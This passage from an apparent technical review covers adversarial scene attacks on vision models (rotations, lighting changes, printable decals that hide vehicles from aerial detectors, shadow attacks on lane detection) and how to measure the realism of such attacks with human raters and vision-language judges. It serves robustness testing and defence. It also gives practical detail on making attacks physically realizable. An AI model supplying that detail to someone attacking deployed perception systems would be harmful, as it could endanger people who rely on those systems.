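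The pairing probably made alterations harder to notice, because at most 200 of the 600 pairs show an altered photograph beside its own original. The rest show two different photographs. People may sometimes have chosen the picture whose subject they preferred, which could explain why they chose the altered image 65% of the time when it showed a merganser (a kind of duck) and 30% of the time when it showed a photocopier.

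People were also choosing the more realistic image, not looking for violations of physics. Participants in the study of broken rooms were told what kinds of fault to look for and did well overall, but they named the correct category only 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the category. A tester should therefore ask separately whether the image looks natural, whether anything in it is impossible, and what it shows. The last question checks label preservation, as in the survey by Jain and colleagues. The test should also include untouched images and obviously broken ones. Nachmias and colleagues discarded about 70% of their workers' answers because they came from workers who failed a check with an obvious fault.

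### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models can rate thousands of images cheaply, but they often accept physically impossible scenes as realistic. Most of the recent evidence comes from video, where some violations, such as a glass that never fills as water is poured into it, are visible only over time, so the results may differ for still images.

*PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested 11 open VLMs on 250 plausible and 250 implausible videos. The models accepted 84% to 98% of the plausible videos but identified only 10% to 62% of the implausible ones. MiniCPM-V 4.5 accepted the most videos overall, including 98% of the plausible ones and 90% of the implausible ones. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,588 pairs of real and impossible videos raised the share of implausible videos it identified from 57% to 76%, and it also accepted slightly more of the plausible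 ones.

The wording of the prompt also affects the model's judgments. On another set of videos, InternVL2.5-26B caught 65% of the implausible videos and accepted 78% of the plausible ones. When the prompt stated that the video was generated, the model caught 90% but accepted only 52%. The sum of the two percentages barely changed, from 143 to 142, so the prompt made the model stricter without making it better at telling the two kinds apart.

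Closed models have had trouble too. *TRAVL* (2025) paired 150 real videos with impossible versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, answered correctly on 41% of the impossible ones.

Newer models are better at judging physical plausibility, but still not reliable. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate the plausibility of videos from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings with reference scores. These scores came from existing annotations for generated videos and were set to 5 for real ones. The rank correlation was 0.61 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, up from 0.33 for GPT-5.2 and 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.6. But when the models had to compare two videos, GPT-6 Sol was right only 54% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 57%. When both videos were real, models tended to pick one instead of calling them equally plausible.

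Some models also gave most videos the same rating. Kimi K2.5 mostly gave the highest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to give the lowest. An average rating of 4.5 from a single judge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how that judge rates real and broken videos.

### Correcting a judge's score

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. For the MIRAGE attack by Wang and colleagues, one judge passed 97% of real images and 80% of a generated set. Suppose, for this example, that the judge also passes 30% of images known to be implausible.

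Let θ be the true share of realistic images in the generated set. The judge passes 97% of those and 30% of the others:

0.80 = 0.97·θ + 0.30·(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.80 − 0.30)/(0.97 − 0.30) ≈ 0.75

A correction from 1978 lowers the estimated share of realistic generated images from 80% to about 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade text.

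The result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge passes 30% of implausible images. If it passed 10%, θ would be 80%, and if it passed 60%, θ would be 54%. If it passed as many as MiniCPM-V 4.5 does, θ would be negative, which would show that MiniCPM-V 4.5's error rates did not apply to these images.

The correction also widens the margin of error. With 100 generated images, the raw 80% has a 95% margin of about 8 points. Dividing by 0.67, the difference between the two pass rates, raises this to 12 points. If each pass rate is also estimated from 100 images, the margin is about 13 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 62% to 87%. The correction is almost useless when the difference between the pass rates is small. With a difference of 0.2, the margin from the generated images alone would be 39 points.

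Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against using one set of judge error rates to compare different models. When one judge graded biology answers, the gap between its pass rates for correct and wrong answers was 0.38 for one model but only 0.09 for another. In one comparison, shared error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

A judge's error rates could differ between attacks, because it may detect floating cars more easily than wrong shadows. For example, a judge might pass 97% of plausible images, but also 30% of the implausible images from a pose attack and 60% of those from a lighting attack. If it then passes 80% of the images from each attack, about 75% of the pose images are actually plausible, compared with 54% of the lighting images. The safest solution is to have people label a random sample of each attack's images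 and calculate the judge's error rates for that attack from those labels.

### Looking for the failure in real footage

Even a perfect judge of realism could not determine how often a scene occurs, so the tester also needs real footage. The tester should select clips that show a given condition, such as a tree's shadow across a lane marking, regardless of whether the model failed on them, and then count the errors.

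A comparison group is also necessary. Suppose the model fails on 12% of 400 scenes with such a shadow and on 5% of 400 similar scenes without one. The 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the shadow probably contributes to the failures. If the clips come from ordinary driving, their number also shows how common the condition is.

Failing to find a condition in real scenes is weaker evidence about whether it is realistic than finding it. If a condition never appears in 6,000 independent scenes, it could still occur in up to about one in 2,000, at 95% confidence. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so an hour of footage from one street provides much less evidence than the same number of independent scenes.

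### Reproducing the scene

Physically reproducing a scene takes the most resources of any check, but it doesn't depend on a renderer. About half of AdvDreamer's effect disappeared when its team filmed real objects, and realism scores alone could not have measured that loss. Reproduction is also evidence that a scene is physically possible and within reach.

The tester should also film the unaltered scene in the same place, in case the camera or the room is causing the errors. For comparison, the tester should film the scene with a random change similar in size to the adversarial one, which AdvDreamer did not do.

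Teams usually reproduce only a few failures in the real world, so it matters how they choose them. If a team draws 12 failures at random and all 12 recur, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 78% of the full set would. If it picks the 12 that look easiest to build, the result applies only to those 12.

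## How plausibility limits change attack strength and realism

Tighter plausibility limits should make an attack weaker and its images more realistic. They can't raise the highest loss an attack could reach, because every scene they allow is also allowed under looser limits. But a real search finds only some of the scenes that fool a model, and it may find more of them under tighter limits. Published attack strength therefore depends on both the model's weaknesses within the limits and the quality of the search.

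### When a tighter limit helps the search

The gap between what a search finds and the true worst case can be very large. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. With only three parameters, they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image and compare it with cheaper searches. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on two sets of photographs:

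| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Two hundred gradient steps did about as much damage as one random change, and ten random changes did far more. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and position vary, so gradient steps, which only move uphill, get stuck on a low one. The grid probably comes close to the true worst case, since accuracy fell only slightly further when *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tried a finer grid of 7,500 combinations in a similar experiment. Such a grid is practical only for a few parameters.

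If the search for an attack stops too early, a constrained attack can appear stronger than an unconstrained one. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied printed patches that make models miss vehicles seen from above. They defined five levels of constraint, from free pixels to a patch with limited detail, few edges, printable colours and a set design. With 400 optimisation steps, the attack was strongest at the middle level. With 3,000 steps, the middle level was no longer strongest, and the success rate fell from 4.2% with free pixels to 0.1% with every constraint. The shorter search probably had too few steps to set the free patch's 196,608 adjustable numbers well.

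A penalty can also help an attack by keeping the search focused on the intended effect. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that makes a detector's box for a vehicle drift away from the vehicle's true position. One term in the objective keeps the box's confidence and shape close to the original. Removing that term lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to less stable optimisation. Another possible reason is that an attack meant to move a box fails if the box disappears.

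### Changing pixels or changing the scene

Zeng and colleagues found early evidence that scene changes succeed less often than pixel changes. They kept every pixel within 18 steps of its original value, on a scale of 255, so a pixel attack could in principle produce any image that the scene attacks produced. The table shows success rates on 233 rendered objects and the typical size of the change for AlexNet, on a scale from 0 to 1:

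| What the search could change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 0.006 |
| Surface directions | 89.3% | 88.4% | 0.011 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 14.2% | 0.026 |
| Material | 18.9% | 3.4% | 0.026 |
| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 94.9% | 0.018 |

Changing the surface directions worked almost as well as changing pixels because the search could tilt the surface separately at every pixel. But an object covered in thousands of independent tilts is hardly more plausible than one covered in noise. Changing the lighting or material affects many pixels at once, so the search can't place a change exactly where the model is sensitive.

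A second test used a more realistic renderer and 14 parameters for lighting, rotation, position and colour. Of 102 images, the scene attack succeeded on 14 for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34, while the pixel attack succeeded on 99 and 102. The scene attack's low success rates don't show that the models were robust to scene changes, because the search had to estimate gradients from small trial changes and stopped after 500 steps for AlexNet and 200 for ResNet-34. Zeng and colleagues had also chosen images that the models classified with high confidence.

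### Two ranges of rotation

Jain and colleagues compared a wide range with a narrow one. They rendered ShapeNet 3D models from 12 categories, such as cars, airplanes and benches, and tested VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, on 3,670 images.

Two of the searches sampled camera angles within ±0.75 radians (43 degrees) or ±0.3 radians (17 degrees). One drew the angles at random, and the other used a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly over a range. Three other searches used gradients. One used only the gradient's sign, one was ordinary gradient descent, and one was a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that causes an error.

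| Search | Limit on the angle, in radians | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.6% |
| Random, narrow | ±0.3 | 83.0% |
| Halton, narrow | ±0.3 | 75.7% |
| Gradient descent | 1.0 | 65.7% |
| Random, wide | ±0.75 | 58.2% |
| Gradient sign | Five steps of 0.15 | 52.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Penalty on the size of the change | 48.5% |
| Halton, wide | ±0.75 | 27.4% |

On average, narrowing the range reduced the damage by about two thirds under Halton sampling and three fifths under random sampling, but the results varied widely between objects. Even in the narrow range, random sampling cut accuracy on buses from 96.9% to 4.0%. Cars make up 42% of the test images, so they strongly influence the overall figures.

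Halton sampling did so well partly because of how the team selected samples. According to the paper's appendix, they drew five samples for each image, kept those that fooled the model, and chose the one with the most confident wrong answer. The accuracy under Halton sampling therefore reflects the model's worst result across five samples per image. The five points also lie far apart, so they can land beyond a region where a gradient search would get stuck.

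The gradient searches also had different feasible sets, since they could move the points of the 3D model as well as the camera, which should have made them stronger. The closest comparison is a run in which the gradient-sign attack could change only the camera angle. Its five steps add up to at most 0.75, the same as the wide sampling range if the units match. Accuracy was 61.5% in this run and 27.4% under Halton sampling, so the gradient search evidently missed many of the failures in that range.

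Jain and colleagues ran their gradient attacks for five steps, each of which requires rendering an image and computing a gradient. Yet they call Halton sampling inefficient because it needs five trials to produce one example.

Spacing samples evenly doesn't always make an attack stronger. On ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, Halton sampling lowered accuracy more than random sampling did in the wide range (to 38.3%, against 52.0%) but less in the narrow range (to 79.3%, against 74.9%).

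### What the realism scores measured

Jain and colleagues published the perceptual metrics LPIPS and FID for each category. The table shows their unweighted averages over the 12 categories, with lower values meaning that the images are closer to the originals:

| Search | Accuracy | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 65.7% | 0.41 | 14.1 |
| Random, wide | 58.2% | 0.48 | 18.2 |
| Gradient sign | 52.9% | 0.42 | 15.2 |
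| Carlini–Wagner | 48.5% | 0.44 | 17.0 |
| Halton, wide | 27.4% | 0.42 | 17.8 |

Stronger attacks did not consistently produce images further from the originals. Halton sampling did far more damage than random sampling, but its images stayed closer to the originals on both metrics. These metrics measure distance from the originals, not plausibility, and the FID values are unreliable for small categories such as mailboxes, which had only 15 test images. The team left out the narrow ranges because those samples were less useful for training, so we can't tell whether narrowing the ranges made the images more realistic.

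In a survey, 30 people each named the object in 15 adversarial images and rated the realism of the change from 1 to 10. They named the object correctly 98% of the time and gave a mean rating of 6.35. The original image appeared beside the altered one for the rating. If people could also see the original when they named the object, the 98% may overestimate how well they recognize objects from the altered images alone.

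The 6.35 is hard to interpret without ratings of unaltered renders, because the renderer may account for some of the lost points. In the same survey, adversarial street scenes from a different renderer scored 4.74, a score that Jain and colleagues attribute to poor rendering quality.

### Gains from retraining

Jain and colleagues then replaced half of the training images with adversarial ones and retrained the classifiers. They tested the results on examples computed against the original model and, on a smaller set of 232 images, on fresh attacks against the retrained model. Each cell gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the three gradient attacks:

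| Attack used for training | VGG-16, old examples | VGG-16, fresh attacks | ResNet-50, old examples | ResNet-50, fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5–65.7% | 48.3–68.5% | 46.9–69.8% | – |
| Gradient sign | 90.7–95.5% | 79.7–87.1% | 93.8–94.6% | 33.1–69.8% |
| Gradient descent | 92.8–94.6% | 79.7–91.0% | 91.4–94.7% | 56.9–86.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 94.2–95.9% | 87.9–91.8% | 89.1–95.5% | 58.6–73.3% |

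After retraining, VGG-16 kept most of its improvement under new attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 98%. Testing on the old examples made the gain look larger than it was, because the model had learned to handle that kind of example but still had other weaknesses.

On ResNet-50, the old examples were seriously misleading. The ordinary model scored 61.2% under gradient descent in the larger test, while the three retrained models scored 33.1%, 56.9% and 58.6% under new attacks. The last column has no baseline because the paper lists the same four scores for the ordinary ResNet-50 as for VGG-16, which is probably a copying error.

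Retraining raised the mean average precision of the street-scene detector SqueezeDet under attack only from 65.9 to 72.8, and lowered it on unaltered scenes from 99.4 to 84.7. These tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they don't show whether the models would withstand other changes.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Several studies report an attack's strength with and without a particular constraint. A weaker attack leaves the model's accuracy higher, has a lower success rate and removes fewer detections.

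| Study | Constraint added | Strength without it | Strength with it | Image measure without it | Image measure with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Halton range cut from ±0.75 to ±0.3 radians | 27.4% accuracy | 75.7% accuracy | LPIPS 0.42 | Not reported |
| Zeng and colleagues | Lighting changes only, instead of pixels | 100% success | 29.6% success | Change of 0.006 | Change of 0.026 |
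| Shrestha and colleagues | All limits on detail, edges, colour and design | 4.2% success | 0.1% success | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ruan and colleagues | Naturalness network in AdvDreamer | 48.6% accuracy | 54.0% accuracy | Realism score 1.60 | Realism score 2.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | Steering towards shadows in MIRAGE | 57.7% of boundaries removed | 57.7% of boundaries removed | Signal-to-noise ratio 30.5 dB | Signal-to-noise ratio 26.6 dB |

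Only Ruan and colleagues rated realism both with and without the constraint. The other image measures are distances from an original. All the attacked models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, so the effects on models in use at the end of 2026 may differ.

A limit greatly weakens an attack when most of the failures lie outside it. VGG-16 made many of its errors at angles between 17 and 43 degrees, so narrowing the range removed them. Dong and colleagues found the opposite with ViewFool. The viewpoints that caused errors were spread so widely that much smaller ranges still contained many of them. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, attacks succeeded more often each time the semantic constraint was loosened, as one would expect if failures lie at many distances from the starting point.

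Strength also depends on how much freedom the search has. The constraints on the printed patches reduced the number of adjustable values from 196,608 to 378. Restricting the lighting attack's search to lamp settings, instead of letting it edit the lighting image, cut the attack's effect by more than half. MIRAGE's text steering leaves every latent value adjustable, so the search can try other changes that might do as much damage.

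Without its naturalness network, AdvDreamer partly relied on distorted images, so some of the 5 points of attack strength it loses with the network may not have been real. If so, the loss is small compared with the benefit of a cleaner test.

Replacing one set of options with another can strengthen or weaken an attack. Shrestha and colleagues compared patches in evenly spaced colours with patches in colours measured from a real printer. The printer's colours raised the success rate on the segmentation model DeepLabv3 from 65.5% to 77.5%, but lowered it on CLIPSeg, which finds objects from a text description, from 55.3% to 43.4%. Having fewer or duller colours did not explain the difference. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

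For the same reason, scores from different feasible sets, as in the lighting comparison, can't be used to rank search methods. A fair ranking requires the same feasible set, model, images and number of trials. Measuring the effect of a limit requires keeping the search the same and changing only the limit.

### What a study should report

A study should state the range of every parameter, with its unit and source, and any joint constraints. If the search uses a penalty, the study should also report the penalty's weight, because a small weight may barely constrain the search.

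The study also needs a baseline of random changes from the same feasible set, with the same number of tries. A search that renders 50 scenes should be compared with the worst of 50 random ones. That worst-case score has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from the average random score. If ten random changes to an ImageNet photograph were independent, the one-change accuracy of 63.4% found by Engstrom and colleagues would imply an accuracy of about 1% for the worst of ten. The measured value was 47.8%, because some photographs are much easier to misclassify than others.

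A control should show what happens without adversarial content. Before attacking SqueezeDet, Jain and colleagues passed the street scenes through the renderer unchanged and retrained the detector on the results, so that they would not count errors caused by rendering flaws alone as successful attacks. For printed patches, Shrestha and colleagues used a control patch of the same size. In one run, the adversarial patch hid 5.3% of vehicles from the detector RetinaNet, but the control hid 3.4%. In their first colour comparison, the printer's colours did better on all six standard segmentation models, but when they repeated it with three random starting points, the result clearly held for only three of the models.

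Testers should plot attack strength against several widths of the allowed range. They can search the narrowest range first and start each wider search from the worst scene found so far, so that the measured strength doesn't fall as the range widens.

The share of proposed scenes that the plausibility rules reject shows how much of the search went to scenes the model was never tested on. If a search proposes 4,000 scenes and the rules reject 90%, the model is tested on only 400. Some searches repair a proposal instead of rejecting it, as Zhang and colleagues do in RedVLA by halving the step. For those searches, the equivalent figure would be how often proposals are repaired.

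The realism score should come from a judge that was not used in the search. AdvDreamer's score doesn't fully meet this condition, because GPT-4o gave the final ratings and had also rated the images used to train the naturalness network. The network may have learned GPT-4o's mistakes along with its good judgments.

The study should also count how many scenes both fool the model and pass the realism check. If 60 of 100 scenes fool the model and 80 pass the check, the number that do both could be from 40 to 60.

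Jain and colleagues already provided much of this for VGG-16:

| Item | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | Sampling ranges, step sizes and bounds | A physical source for the ranges |
| Random baseline | Worst of five, camera angle only | The same baseline with movable 3D points |
| Strength by width | Two widths for sampling | Several widths for each gradient attack |
| Rejected scenes | Nothing | The number rejected, if any |
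| Realism | LPIPS, FID and a survey | Scores for narrow ranges and ratings of unaltered renders |

### Defences built against pixel noise

Training against pixel noise gives little reliable protection against changes to the scene. Engstrom and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 6.0% accuracy under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it had 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network. Combining pixel noise with rotation and shift reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

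Robustness also depends on the kind of noise used in training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested models against 12 kinds of attack. A model trained with a limit on the Euclidean length of the noise was 33.9% accurate under recolouring and 5.3% accurate under a spatial distortion. Another, trained with a limit on the largest pixel change, was 67.8% and 43.5% accurate. But the first model classified only 0.5% of images correctly under all 12 attacks, and the second only 13.2%.

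Defences that clean the image work by removing added noise, but a photograph of a turned car or a wet road contains none. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that compression defences resist attacks better when they rebuild the input as a realistic image. A good reconstruction preserves the meaningful content, so it should also preserve an adversarial shadow. This may partly explain why filters and purification restored so few of the boundaries that MIRAGE removed.

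Zeng and colleagues suggested another defence, which removes pixel noise by estimating the 3D scene behind an image and rendering it again. If a semantic attack rotated a car, an accurate reconstruction would show the car at the same rotated angle, and the model would probably make the same mistake.

Similarly, a filter that rejects unrealistic inputs could stop crude attacks, but it would let through every plausible scene that fools the model. The most relevant measure of risk for a system with such a filter is therefore the attack strength among scenes that pass it.

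Training on difficult scenes addresses the model's weakness more directly. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the grid search from 31.4% to 52.8% without reducing accuracy on unaltered photographs. Training with random rotations and shifts, without choosing the worst, raised accuracy under the grid search only to 32.9%.
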